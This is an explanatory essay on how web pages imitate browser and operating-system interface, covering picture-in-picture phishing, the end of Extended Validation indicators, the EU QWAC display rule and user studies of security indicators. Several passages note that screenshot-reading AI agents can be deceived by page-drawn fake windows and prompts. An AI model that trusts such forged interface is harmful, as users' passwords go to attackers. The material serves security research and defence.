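# How web pages imitate the browser's own interface, and what that means for AI agents that read screenshots

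## Who controls which pixels in a browser window

In interface spoofing, a web page deceives a user by imitating part of the browser or operating system, such as an address bar or a password prompt. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, a guide for engineers working on the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, lists it as one of the two main attacks on a browser's interface. A forged password prompt does harm when someone types a password into it, because the password goes to whoever runs the page. Computer scientists were describing such tricks by 1996, and the weakness remains because browsers are supposed to let a site decide what its own page looks like.

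### Chrome, viewport and origin

Interface designers call the frame around an application's content its chrome. In a browser, according to *Chrome* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the word covers every visible part except the web pages themselves, including the tabs, toolbars and menu bar. The designers of Google's browser, which is also named Chrome, wrote in Chromium Blog's *Content, not 'Chrome'* (2008) that they had tried to eliminate as much of this frame as possible so that web applications would feel like ordinary desktop programs. The drawback is that the browser also uses the frame to show which site the user has reached.

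The rectangle left for the page is the viewport, which Google Fonts' *Viewport* describes as the display surface without the tabs, address bar and other chrome. A page can fill this rectangle with text, pictures, animation and buttons that respond to the mouse, and the browser renders a picture of an address bar the same way as any other picture. A page can also request a pop-up window, which is a second, usually smaller browser window with its own viewport.

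Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of two pages on example.com, one loaded over http and the other over https. Their origins are (http, example.com, 80) and (https, example.com, 443), so the browser stops a script on the first page from accessing the second. This is meant to let people visit sites they distrust without those sites interfering with what they do elsewhere.

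This isolation stops a page at an attacker's origin from reading a bank's page, but not from displaying a close likeness of that page and of the browser around it. *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, a 2005 paper by Ye, Smith and Anthony from Dartmouth College, describes the problem with two functions. When a browser fetches a page P from a server A, it draws content(P), the page itself, and status(P, A), the browser's own report on where the page came from and how it travelled. Spoofing succeeds when an attacker's server A can supply a page P_A such that content(P_A) overlaps with status(P_B, B), the report the browser would give for an honest page P_B from an honest server B.

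A forgery can work without matching the real interface pixel for pixel, as long as people can't tell the difference. Ye and her co-authors drew two requirements from this. People must be able to tell the outputs of the two functions apart, and the status output must never be empty. The second requirement is needed because an attacker could otherwise open a genuine window that has no status display and supply the missing display himself.

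### The line of death and its zones

Users can usually tell status from content by its position. The browser draws the top strip of the window and the page draws everything below it, so a user who trusts only the top strip should be safe. Eric Lawrence described this boundary in *The Line of Death*, published on his blog, textslashplain, in January 2017. He was then an engineer on Google Chrome and had earlier been a program lead for Internet Explorer at Microsoft, according to The Register's *Chrome dev explains how modern browsers make secure UI just about impossible*. He had recently heard others use the phrase "line of death" and did not claim it as his own.

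Page content cannot appear above the line. Ye and colleagues tried to lay their own graphics over a real location bar and padlock, and failed. Lawrence also complained that nobody points the line out to users and that some of what appears above it comes from the attacker. He therefore redrew the window as four zones.

Zone 1 is the tab, where the browser shows an icon and a title that the page's author chooses. A fraudulent page can therefore display a payment company's logo and name inside genuine browser chrome without the browser verifying either.

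Zone 2, the domain name in the address bar, is the best evidence in the window. Over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's transfer protocol, the domain correctly identifies the site at the other end of the connection, but it doesn't show who owns that site. Lawrence gives the example of paypal-account.com, which may be the domain the user loaded but has nothing to do with paypal.com. Attackers were using such lookalike names long before he wrote. In *Building Trusted Paths for Web Browsers*, Ye (2002) recounts how one group cloned PayPal's site at a host called "paypai" and used email to draw in customers, who gave up their passwords. She also describes a fake Bloomberg press release that Gary Hoke posted in 1999 about PairGain Technologies, whose share price then rose by a third. Hoke hid the host's name by linking to its numerical address.

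Reading a domain correctly is a skill few users have. In her 2019 talk *The URLephant in the Room*, Emily Stark, who later headed work on Google Chrome's security interface, argued that many users rarely notice the address bar and do not know how to interpret the address it shows. An attacker can also craft an address that even an expert would misread.

In Chromium-based browsers, the address bar is both a display and a text field. If a page persuades someone to drag a link into the bar, the dropped text stays there even though the browser hasn't loaded the link. The page can then change its own content to match, so the real address bar, above the line, shows the address of a site the user has not reached. Lawrence treats this as a complication of Zone 2.

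Zone 3 is the path, which is everything after the domain in the address, and the site's owner can write anything there. In account-update.com/paypal.com/, "paypal.com" is only a folder name. Lawrence thought a deceptive path was less convincing than a deceptive domain but possibly harder to block. A deceptive domain appears in the domain name system, the directory that matches names to machines, and often in Certificate Transparency logs, the public registers of website certificates. Defenders can search both, but neither records paths.

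Zone 4 is the page area. "Nothing in this area is to be believed," Lawrence wrote, and that includes a drawing of a complete second browser window, known as a picture-in-picture attack. Web applications have untrusted areas of their own, and can make the mistake of putting trusted notices in them. Outlook.com used to confirm that a message came from a trusted sender by displaying a notice in the same area as the message, and phishers began to put identical notices at the top of their emails.

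The zones also shift. Fullscreen mode can turn the whole display into Zone 4. Since version 105 of Microsoft Edge, an installed web application can control nearly every pixel of its window. Lawrence considered the need for installation a high bar for an attacker, since anyone who can persuade a user to install a malicious application could probably persuade them to do something worse. Browsers also let some of their own prompts extend over the page because the strip above the line is so small. For a time, these prompts had a small arrow pointing back up to the strip, and some sites copied the arrow.

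Browser makers still use the line as a working rule, though they concede that it does little for users. Chromium's guide tells engineers to place trustworthy interface above the line, or at least to anchor it there. It also reports, without giving figures, that Chromium's own research found that users understand the concept poorly, and that position matters less to them than familiarity and visual cues such as logos or account names. This is a problem for the scheme because logos are among the easiest things on the screen for a page to copy, while position above the line is the one property it can't fake.

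### Web spoofing before the phrase

The argument against relying on position is about twenty years older than Lawrence's post. In 1996 J. D. Tygar and Alma Whitten of Carnegie Mellon University presented an attack using a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside the browser. The applet displayed imitations of secure dialog boxes and sent what the user typed to the attacker. According to USENIX's summary of the talk, *WWW Electronic Commerce and Java Trojan Horses*, someone asked Whitten why users could not identify the genuine boxes by their location. She answered that pages may occupy the entire display. She proposed personalising the trusted windows, for example with a background that the user would recognise and an attacker could not easily predict.

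The term "web spoofing" came from Princeton in 1996. *Web Security Hole Revealed* (O'Keefe, 1996), a press release dated 12 December, announced that Edward Felten's group had found a way for any server to place itself between a user and the rest of the web. *Web Spoofing* (Felten, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) described the result as a "shadow copy" of the entire World Wide Web. The victim's requests all passed through the attacker's machine, which could record passwords and alter data travelling in either direction. The group also forged many of the browser's signals to keep the victim from noticing. For the padlock, however, they used a real encrypted connection to their own server, so an attacker would need a certificate and might be traced through it.

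Other researchers had trouble reproducing the Princeton attack, and browsers changed quickly. In *Web Spoofing Revisited* (2002), Ye, Yuan and Smith took up the question again at Dartmouth. A later account by Ye and colleagues describes how, after failing to paint over the real bars, they opened a pop-up window with only the location bar switched off. Some configurations of Netscape displayed a warning, and Internet Explorer left a visible gap where the bar should have been. Neither problem occurred when they switched off every bar, and they could then fill the empty window with pictures of the missing parts, which responded to the mouse roughly as the originals did. They no longer needed a real encrypted connection, because the padlock was now a picture too, and in the Netscape version a click on the security icon opened a forged certificate. However, a fake certificate window had three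 buttons in its corner where the real one had a single button, and the page could not reproduce the user's browsing history. The group argued that they had broken none of the browser's rules, because the browser had displayed only harmless graphics that looked like its own signals.

Browsers could forbid windows without bars, which would satisfy the requirement that status never be empty. The Dartmouth group rejected this, partly because they expected sites that relied on pop-up advertising to resist, and partly because a page can always display an image of a window with any bars. A page can also copy a fixed coloured border, so putting one around trusted windows would fail too. The group wanted a trusted path, a channel from the browser to the user that page content cannot imitate, and they concluded that any such channel must contain something the server cannot predict. Their prototype,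 built into the Mozilla browser, gave every window a thick border that switched between two styles at random, in step with a small reference window. If the border makes one random choice every half second and the user looks for five seconds, a forger has to guess ten choices and succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts.

The study tested the borders on 37 students. With the reference window present, 89% correctly identified a trusted window and 89% an untrusted one. These results are good, but the students had just been briefed on the borders and told to watch them, which rarely happens in ordinary browsing. Only a quarter of them said they always checked the browser's security features before submitting private information. The study supports the claim that people can read such a signal, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would look for it.

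### The attacker's position

From here on, we assume, as Ye and colleagues did, that the attacker can reach the user's machine only through the web pages it requests, and that the browser's protections all work as advertised. He can register a domain, obtain a valid certificate for it and put anything he likes in the viewport. He can also send links and buy advertisements to attract visitors. He has no malicious software on the machine and no browser flaw to exploit. For example, he can display a bank's logo as his page's tab icon, but he can't use the icon to run code, as a 2005 Firefox flaw recalled by The Register allowed. An engineer can patch the Firefox flaw, but there is nothing comparable to patch when a page displays a bank's logo, because the browser is working as intended.

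The viewer in all this early work was a person. Companies now also offer screenshot-reading agents, AI systems that receive images of a screen and reply with clicks and keystrokes on a user's behalf. When a screenshot covers the whole window, the agent receives the browser chrome and the page as one grid of pixels, in which only the layout indicates the line of death. The user may not be watching closely enough to help, or may not know what to watch for. Commenting on Anthropic's approach to browser agents, software developer Willison (2025) called it unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about the security risks. The agent therefore has to make some of these judgments itself, such as whether a password prompt is real or drawn by the page.

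## Picture-in-picture attacks and the end of Extended Validation indicators

In a picture-in-picture attack, the page draws the whole second window itself, so it doesn't need a pop-up with its bars switched off, as the Dartmouth forgery did. The real address bar still shows the attacker's domain, but the visitor sees what looks like another window in front, with the bank's domain in its address bar.

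### How the fake window works and what gives it away

The attacker copies the frame that the operating system puts around every window, including the close and maximise buttons. Inside the frame, the attacker places an address bar showing any address they choose and, below it, a copy of the bank's login page that sends them whatever the visitor types. Scripts make the parts respond to the mouse.

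Jackson, Simon and colleagues built a window of this kind, a working imitation of Internet Explorer 7, for an experiment described in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007). People could follow links inside the window, close it and drag it around. Clicking the padlock opened forged certificate details, and a fake phishing filter reported that the site was not suspicious.

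A page can't draw outside its viewport, so a fake window dragged towards the edge of the real one would have stopped there. Dragging it only within the page wouldn't have exposed it. The fake window also couldn't maximise, so a window that did was genuine. A genuine window might also fail to maximise, because some legitimate sites open fixed-size pop-ups. Pages have since gained fullscreen mode, which makes the maximise test less reliable than it was in 2007.

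Window focus is another cue. Windows XP, the operating system in the experiment, brightens the title bar only of the window receiving keystrokes. To type into the fake window, the visitor must have the real window around it in focus, so two title bars look active at once. Jackson and colleagues thought this difference too subtle for most people to remember. They also noted that the address bar is more reliable for people who browse in only one window, and that browsers had begun to block pop-ups and open links in tabs.

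### An experiment with 27 people

The experiment also tested a new kind of website certificate. An ordinary, domain-validated certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, while an Extended Validation (EV) certificate also confirms the legal identity of the business behind the site, which must be incorporated and have a registered office. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green on sites with an EV certificate and displayed details of the owner. A phisher was not supposed to be able to get one in a bank's name, so a customer who noticed that the address bar was not green could leave before typing a password.

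Jackson and colleagues ran their sessions in September 2006. They had invited 27 people to a study of the "usability of online banking" without mentioning security, and they divided them at random into three groups. Each participant first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites with account details from the experimenters. The trained group saw the green bar on both sites and read excerpts from the browser's help file about EV and about the phishing filter, which warns of suspicious sites. The untrained group saw the green bar without any explanation, and the control group never saw it. Everyone then opened 12 numbered links in random order and judged whether each site was legitimate or a fraudulent copy.

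Some links led to real pages, including a confusing PayPal page that asked for a password but no username. Three led to fake browser windows. Others led to lookalike domains, or homographs, such as www.bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w.

| What participants saw | Share who judged it legitimate |
|---|---|
| Fake window in the same colours as the real one | 63% |
| Fake window in different colours | 63% |
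| Homograph domain without a warning | 48% |
| Homograph domain with a yellow "suspicious page" warning | 11% |
| Numerical address that the phishing filter blocked | 0% |

Only three people rejected all three fake windows, and none did so by spotting a flaw in the picture. Two tried functions the imitation lacked, such as right-clicking, and became suspicious when nothing happened. The third refused to accept any pop-up window as legitimate.

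The warning may not account for all of the drop from 48% to 11%, because the homographs with and without it imitated different sites. Those with a warning imitated PayPal, which 16 of the participants had used, while those without one imitated Bank of the West, which none had heard of. Jackson and colleagues found no significant effect of having a PayPal account, though with 27 people they could easily have missed one. The typeface also mattered. An earlier study by Dhamija and colleagues had fooled 91% of its participants with the "vvest" address in Firefox on a Mac, where the address bar left no gap between the two v's. Internet Explorer on Windows left a small gap in the address bar but none in its certificate window, and one participant who looked only at the certificate window accepted the site.

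EV made no measurable difference to how the untrained group performed compared with the controls, and nobody in that group mentioned the colour of the address bar when the experimenters asked what they had relied on. Four people in the trained group did mention it, but that group accepted the fake windows more often than the controls did (p = .042). The trained group also accepted the confusing but genuine PayPal page more often.

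Jackson and colleagues blamed the help file. Several trained participants had focused on its description of phishing warnings and expected every fraudulent page to trigger one. When no warning appeared, they assumed the page was safe and ignored the missing green bar. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because the trained participants had read about both EV and the warnings. The researchers planned a follow-up with training on EV alone.

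The evidence that training backfired is also statistically weak. The significant differences between groups had p-values from .031 to .042, and none would remain significant after correction for even two comparisons. The finding that people accepted fake windows is better supported, because it uses data from all 27 participants, who knew they were looking for fraud. In ordinary browsing people are trying to do something else, so Jackson and colleagues treated their results as an upper bound on how well the indicators work. They acknowledged that EV might become more useful once more banks adopted it and the public became familiar with it.

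The paper soon reached a W3C mailing list on browser security. Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for the certificate company VeriSign, said the attack was on Internet Explorer's display, not on the concept of EV. He didn't see how he could mistake a browser inside a browser for a real one. Staikos (2007), a developer of the KDE desktop software, replied that the attack was old and worked against any indicator, and that only a customisable interface had any chance of defeating it.

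### Themes, secret images and petnames

Whitten had suggested customising trusted windows as early as 1996. A user might choose an unusual colour theme, or a secret image that only the genuine interface displays. Bank of the West had announced plans for a secret-image scheme. Jackson and colleagues noted that all such schemes rely on the user to stop when the personal detail is missing.

Their own colour results cast doubt on this assumption, since the fake windows in the wrong colours did as well as those in the right ones. Participants weren't told to watch the colours, and the researchers thought training might help. But most participants found the mismatch hard to see even when the experimenters pointed it out in the debriefing. People may have become used to mismatched windows from programs such as iTunes, which kept a Mac-like appearance on Windows. The researchers thought a custom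 icon in the address bar might work better than a theme.

Lawrence, who was on the Internet Explorer team at the time, describes on textslashplain how he gave up on personalisation. A Fortune 500 financial company was considering whether to start issuing EV certificates, and its representatives told the team that picture-in-picture attacks were a fatal flaw. Lawrence said he didn't find the attack very plausible. The representatives replied that they had passed a screenshot around their whole information security department and nobody could tell it was a picture-in-picture attack, then slid a colour print of it across the table.

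Lawrence saw the trick at once, because the outer browser was running on Windows Vista with its transparent theme, while the page inside it contained a picture of a browser on Windows XP with its bright blue theme. His relief ended when he realised that a whole department of security staff had missed this obvious difference, and he writes that his hopes for personalisation "died that day".

This anecdote involves only one image, and a printed window is hard to judge because nobody can drag it or click on its padlock. The security staff had only visual cues, and an AI agent has no more than that when it reads a single screenshot. Still, the anecdote is consistent with the laboratory result, and it suggests that expertise alone doesn't make people notice the wrong theme.

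Lawrence's favourite alternative was the petname, an idea of Tyler Close's. The browser would mark each site with a name or icon unique to the user. Lawrence compares it to an icon computed from the site's certificate and a random value, so that two people see different icons for the same bank. When a reader asked why an attacker couldn't fake the petname, the reply was that the attacker would have to know which one the user had. Petnames would also have helped to expose fraudulent certificates, because a site with a different certificate would suddenly look different. Petnames improve on themes by identifying a particular site, but they too protect only users who notice that the familiar mark is missing.

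Other proposals tried to reduce how much the user had to notice. One certificate company built an extension that dimmed the rest of the screen when the user pointed at the genuine EV badge. A page can't dim the browser's own frame, so the effect would have been hard to copy, but the user had to think to point at the badge. Another team proposed using software to analyse the image of each web page for anything that resembled a fake badge.

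### Misleading company names

By the late 2010s, Google Chrome, Firefox and Safari had all displayed the company name from an EV certificate in the address bar. The name was often unhelpful. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the personal finance site mint.com, whose certificate belonged to "Intuit Inc."

The EV indicator could also mislead users. One researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified", and browsers would have displayed those words beside the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a "Stripe, Inc." in Kentucky and obtained a valid EV certificate for it (Lindsay, 2026, *Who killed the EV cert?*). The payments company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that each US state runs its own company register,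 so a name registered in one state remains available in another. The certificate recorded the state of incorporation, but the browser displayed only the company's name and country.

### What happened when Google Chrome hid the name

Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested the indicator on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For two weeks in January 2019, Google Chrome hid the company name from 1% of the users of its standard release, who saw only a padlock on EV sites. Another 1% continued to see the name. Each group contained millions of installations. To the first group, a real EV site looked the same as a perfect phishing copy that lacked only the EV certificate. If people relied on the name, this group should have hesitated.

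Users behaved almost the same whether the browser showed or hid the certificate holder's name. They submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to EV pages when the name was visible and on 43.49% when it was hidden. They accepted the browser's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.52% of the time with the name and 55.91% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in form submissions ran from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, which rules out a large effect across EV sites as a whole.

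People who could see the name opened the browser's Page Info panel on 0.25% of EV page loads, against 0.02% for those who couldn't, but they used its functions hardly more often. The researchers could not tell whether people were curious or had clicked a large target by accident. When the researchers looked separately at the 20 most popular EV sites, only one showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. It had 14.31 visits per user instead of 18.57, and the researchers could not adjust that figure for how much each person browsed.

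These were genuine sites, so the people who carried on were right to do so. The defence required them to react to the missing company name, and the experiment shows that they didn't. It could not detect subtler reactions, such as using a throwaway password, and it didn't cover sites with an obviously wrong address, where a missing name might have made people check more carefully. It also didn't cover picture-in-picture attacks, in which the page can draw the company name along with the rest of the fake browser window.

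Thompson and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to address two questions that the field data couldn't. To test Carroll's trick, they showed 1,242 of them a PayPal or HSBC login page with a correct, missing or wrong country code beside the company name. Changing or removing the code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group remarked on it. One participant had never noticed "MX" on a PayPal page before but thought it "seems legit". The other participants saw either Safari's older display, which included the company name, or its newer one, which showed only the domain in green. The choice of display made no significant difference to their comfort either.

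The team, which included Emily Stark, also tested whether displaying the domain more prominently would help people identify a site. They showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, a host that belongs to tinyurl.com, in seven address bar designs. When asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google and 13% relied on the actual address. No design made people significantly less willing to log in. Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should focus on active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user when a domain looks suspiciously like a popular one.

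### Removal from the address bar

Apple had moved first. In September 2018, Hunt reported in *Extended validation certificates are dead* that Safari had dropped the company name on iPhones and would drop it on the Mac a week later, though the green domain stayed for the time being. On 8 August 2019, O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome 77 would move the name into Page Info, behind a click on the padlock. Four days later, Thayer (2019) announced a similar move for Firefox 70 in *Intent to Ship*. According to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*, the two releases were due on 10 September and 22 October, and Microsoft's new Chromium-based Edge had no EV indicator.

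Chromium's developers cited the research when explaining the change, but also the space the badge took up, the confusing company names and a general plan to treat a secure connection as normal instead of highlighting it. They conceded that no single study proves the indicator useless or beyond repair. Mozilla's developers also complained that, eighteen months after Carroll's demonstration, they had seen no change that dealt with companies with the same name. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019), published at the time of the release, cited Thompson and colleagues as well.

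### The certificate industry's reply

Companies that sell EV certificates argued that sites using them are much safer. *Relative Incidence of Phishing Among DV, OV, and EV Encrypted Websites* (Bailey, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reported this from an initial study by employees of Entrust Datacard and Comodo, which both issued certificates. In June 2019, *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, by Saltaformaggio and Konte of Georgia Tech, supplied more data. The two researchers compared the domains of 2.6 million EV certificates with blacklists, malware data and underground marketplaces, according to Sectigo's *New Research on EV SSL Security from Georgia Tech*. In a statement published by Sectigo, which itself sells EV certificates, Saltaformaggio put the probability that an EV certificate belongs to a bad domain below 0.013% and concluded that consumers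 should treat EV as a sign of a trusted domain.

The figure may well be right, but it doesn't measure what the browser makers had asked about. The honesty of EV sites protects a customer only if she notices when a site lacks EV and leaves. Most honest websites use ordinary certificates, so a missing company name gives her little reason for alarm. EV certificates also had a criminal market, which Maimon, Wu and colleagues investigated on the darknet in *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*.

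Sectigo's *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator* called the decision ill-considered and harmful to security. In the discussion that followed Thayer's announcement, the software executive Jakob Bohm argued that the only insecure thing about Firefox's indicator was that it left out the state and town. If anything had to change, he wanted to merge the requirements for EV with those for organisation-validated certificates, an intermediate class with a less detailed check on the owner, and have browsers keep distinguishing these certificates from domain-validated ones. He gave the example of a customer who mistypes a bank's address and lands on a fraudulent site with an ordinary padlock. If the address bar showed EV information, he argued, the customer could see without clicking that the company name was missing or wrong. Peter Gutmann replied that EV worked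 this way in theory, but that a decade of data showed no benefit except to the finances of the companies selling it.

Entrust Datacard proposed a compromise in which browsers would show a green padlock and green domain only for EV sites and show the owner's identity after one click. It modelled this on Safari's earlier display, which is close to the green-domain version that Thompson and colleagues had found no better or worse than showing the company name. Entrust (2019) meanwhile told its customers that only the display was changing, not the technical properties of their certificates.

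### The European display rule

The European Union has since legislated in the opposite direction. Regulation 2024/1183 amended the EU's law on electronic identification to require browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs, and to display the identity data in them (Better Regulation, *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication*, 2024). Like an EV certificate, a QWAC contains the verified identity of a site's owner, but EU law regulates the system behind it.

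Dikshit et al. (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, trace the dispute over this obligation between security researchers and browser makers who warned that it would harm trust and interoperability, and supporters who called those warnings disinformation. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) argued for keeping QWACs separate from the certificates that secure connections. It also contrasted the clear display the law envisages with years of experience with showing users more security information.

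As of October 2026, the rule has not yet brought an indicator back. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* set the technical standards in December 2025, and they apply from 6 January 2027, according to the copy in iGrant.io's *eIDAS* documentation. Lindsay, whose company QWAC.com promotes the certificates, also says browsers must support them from January 2027. He describes a design in which a site keeps its ordinary certificate for encryption and adds a second one for identity, cryptographically linked to the first. This would let a site with a free certificate prove who owns the site.

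A browser maker could argue that it meets a duty to display identity data by showing the data in a panel behind a click, where EV details already sit, rather than putting the company name back beside the address. The results of Thompson and colleagues suggest that few people would act on the name if it did return to the address bar. A picture-in-picture page could also copy it as easily as it copied the green bar. Lindsay expects AI agents to help revive website identity. Software can check a certificate without any indicator, but an agent that works only from screenshots would depend on the same display, which a page can forge.

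## Whether people notice and heed browser security indicators

A security indicator protects people only if they look at it, understand it and act on it, usually by leaving the site. Many experiments record only whether people act. Thompson and colleagues hid the company name from some Google Chrome users and saw almost no change in behaviour, but they couldn't tell from their data whether people had overlooked the name, misunderstood it or decided that it didn't matter. Browser designers need to know which, because the remedies differ. A larger padlock might help people who never glance at the address bar, but it would mislead those who think a padlock means the shop is honest.

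### Where people look

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), asked 22 university students and staff to tell genuine websites from fraudulent ones. The participants saw 19 sites in random order. Seven were genuine, nine were copies of phishing sites from the summer of 2005, and three were fakes the researchers had built with more advanced tricks. The participants knew they were looking for fakes and could click around each site. On average they judged 11.6 of the 19 correctly, with scores from 6 to 18.

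Five of the 22 participants never looked at the address bar, the status bar or the browser's other security signs. The average error rate for the whole group was 40%, though the paper's abstract seems to attribute that figure to these five alone. Age, sex, education and hours of computer use did not correlate significantly with vulnerability, but a sample of 22 could reliably detect only a strong correlation.

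Dhamija and her co-authors inferred where people had looked from what they said and did. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) used an eye tracker in *Why phishing still works*. They explained phishing to 21 people and then showed them 24 websites. They used Google Chrome because they thought it had the most prominent security indicators. The participants recognised 53% of the 14 phishing sites and 79% of the 10 genuine ones. They spent almost a minute and a half on each site and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

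On average, the participants spent 85% of their viewing time on the page and 6% on the parts of the browser chrome that carry security information. At some point in the hour, 95% of them looked at the "https" at the start of the address and 90% glanced at the padlock. Most of these looks were brief, and eye tracking doesn't show whether someone who glances at a padlock notices its state.

Participants who spent more time looking at the browser chrome scored higher (r = 0.55). The correlation was weaker for the security-related parts alone (r = 0.40) and was significant only on a one-tailed test. People who can already read an address have more reason to look at it, so neither correlation shows that making people look at the address bar would protect them. Lin and colleagues had earlier tested highlighting the domain name. According to Alsharnouby and colleagues, the highlighting was only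 marginally successful, even when the researchers explicitly drew users' attention to the address bar.

### What people take the signs to mean

Of the 21 eye-tracked participants, the one who paid the most attention to padlocks accepted all but one of the fraudulent bank sites. The researchers had given most of these sites certificates, so the browser displayed a green padlock. He said he rejected the other site because it had a grey padlock with a yellow warning sign. He had noticed the padlock and acted on it, but he thought it meant the site was honest, when it shows only that the connection is encrypted. Ten participants said they checked for "https". Of those who claimed to know why it mattered, 80% did not really understand what it implied.

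Participants were no better at reading addresses. The researchers registered cartelon.ca, a misspelling of the participants' university domain, carleton.ca, and only three people noticed. Others rejected the misspelled sites for mistaken reasons. Two, for example, thought a genuine address would have been carleton.ca/culearn instead of culearn.carleton.ca. The 53% detection rate therefore overstates how well people understood what they saw.

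The results varied widely between attacks:

| What participants saw | Share who recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Copy of a bank's site at the wrong address | 33% |
| Copy of PayPal's site at a numerical address | 38% |
| Password pop-up over the university's real home page | 38% |
| Amazon login page with a picture of a second browser toolbar | 62% |
| Pop-up covering the whole of the real Facebook page | 62% |
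| Page offering to check whether a credit card had been compromised | 95% |

The bank in the first row is CIBC, the hardest of five to recognise. Participants did best on the credit card page, where they only had to know that giving a card number to a stranger is a bad idea and didn't need to read any browser indicator.

The Amazon page was a crude picture-in-picture attack. It showed a picture of a toolbar, with Amazon's address and a green padlock, directly below the real toolbar, which showed a different address and no padlock. The researchers had hoped that most people would catch it, but 8 of the 21 accepted it. They suggested that years of add-on toolbars had left users with little idea of what belongs at the top of a browser window.

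The university pop-up was even more effective, although its own address bar showed a plainly wrong address. In a browser-in-the-browser attack, the page draws the pop-up itself and can show the correct address in it. Most of these participants missed the wrong address, so seeing the correct one would hardly have made them more suspicious.

Chromium's *Security UX* page notes that people, including developers, tend not to understand origins but do tend to understand hostnames, so it proposes simplifying the address display accordingly. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that people understand hostnames less well than this assumes. Most participants said they didn't know the difference between a domain and a subdomain, which people need to know to recognize a deceptive hostname that begins with a bank's name and ends with an attacker's domain.

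People also struggle to identify the source of genuine interface elements. In *Who am I Talking to?*, Google researchers Harbach and Johnson (2026) surveyed 4,400 American adults who used Chrome at least weekly, 2,376 on Windows computers and 2,024 on Android phones. They showed participants screenshots of genuine interface elements and asked them to pick from a list who was responsible for each one. Participants chose correctly 55% of the time on desktop computers and 53% on phones.

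Familiarity and strong brand cues, such as logos, were associated with better answers, but position on the screen made very little difference. This is direct evidence against expecting users to rely on the line of death, and it quantifies a weakness that Chromium's guide for engineers describes without numbers. Harbach and Johnson deliberately left forgeries out of the survey, and they didn't test whether people who misidentify a prompt are more likely to fall for a fake one. They argue only that how well people recognise real prompts will affect how easily a forgery succeeds.

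Adding a logo doesn't necessarily help either. In a second survey, of 3,057 people, Harbach and Johnson put a "Security & Privacy" brand on the prompt in which Android asks whether an app may use the microphone. The brand did not help participants identify the prompt's source, but it did help people with non-Samsung phones work out where to change the setting later. The researchers suspect that such cues work only after long exposure and warn that attackers can copy them.

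### From suspicion to action

Even people who see a warning and understand it may carry on. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested this in 2006 with security toolbars, browser add-ons that showed information about the current site. Participants handled email as the assistant to a fictional man, and some of the messages led to phishing sites. Dhamija and colleagues report that the sites tricked participants into giving up information 34% of the time even when the toolbars signalled a problem. Some participants had not looked at the toolbar, although the researchers had asked them to. Others had seen the warning but explained it away because the page looked right.

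People playing a role in a study risk only invented data. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues therefore had some of their 67 bank customers log in to their own accounts while others played a role. They first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and everyone still entered their password. Next they removed the picture each customer had chosen to confirm that the bank's site was real, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in. Finally they replaced the login page with a warning, which stopped some people but far from all.

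A blog post about the paper *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007) attributes much of people's failure to heed these indicators to inconsistent websites. PayPal, for example, had several login pages that all looked different. A customer whose usual login picture is missing will probably assume that this page doesn't use one. Because that guess is usually correct, it is hard to train people out of making it.

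The role players in the experiment behaved significantly less securely than the people using their own passwords, so the rates from role-playing studies such as the toolbar experiment may overstate how careless people are. Telling participants to look for fakes, as Dhamija and Alsharnouby did, probably has the opposite effect. Neither kind of study gives a reliable estimate of how often phishing works in daily life. Role-playing can't explain why 23 of 25 people typed their own bank passwords, though being in a study may have reassured them.

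In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues avoided some of these problems by hiding the purpose of their experiment. They asked 504 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to evaluate web games. One game site claimed that it had to install software from Microsoft or Apple, then drew a copy of the window the participant's operating system uses to ask for a password. In the most effective versions, more than 20% of participants entered what they later admitted was their computer's real password.

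Many of those who refused had not noticed the forgery. They more often said they were worried about installing the software than that they thought someone was trying to steal their password. Counting only the passwords entered would therefore have overstated how many people spotted the attack.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. A commenter on textslashplain, who described himself as a seasoned expert in the area, recalled that his arm moved towards a simple OK/Cancel prompt, even though he knew it was fake, before he stopped himself.

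### Warnings that interrupt

A padlock or a company name is a passive indicator, which people can ignore while they get on with their task. An interrupting warning blocks the page until the user makes a choice, so nobody can miss it as five of Dhamija's participants missed the address bar, but people may still not obey it. When Dhamija and colleagues showed their 22 participants a pop-up warning about a certificate, 15 clicked past it without hesitation.

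Later warnings filled the whole page. In the 2015 eye-tracking study, 15 of 21 participants turned back at Google Chrome's deep red certificate warning. The site behind it was a genuine university survey, but 18 of the 21 judged it to be phishing. One participant had a sensible rule for such cases, which was to continue if he had followed a link within a website he trusted and turn back if he had arrived from a search engine or an email.

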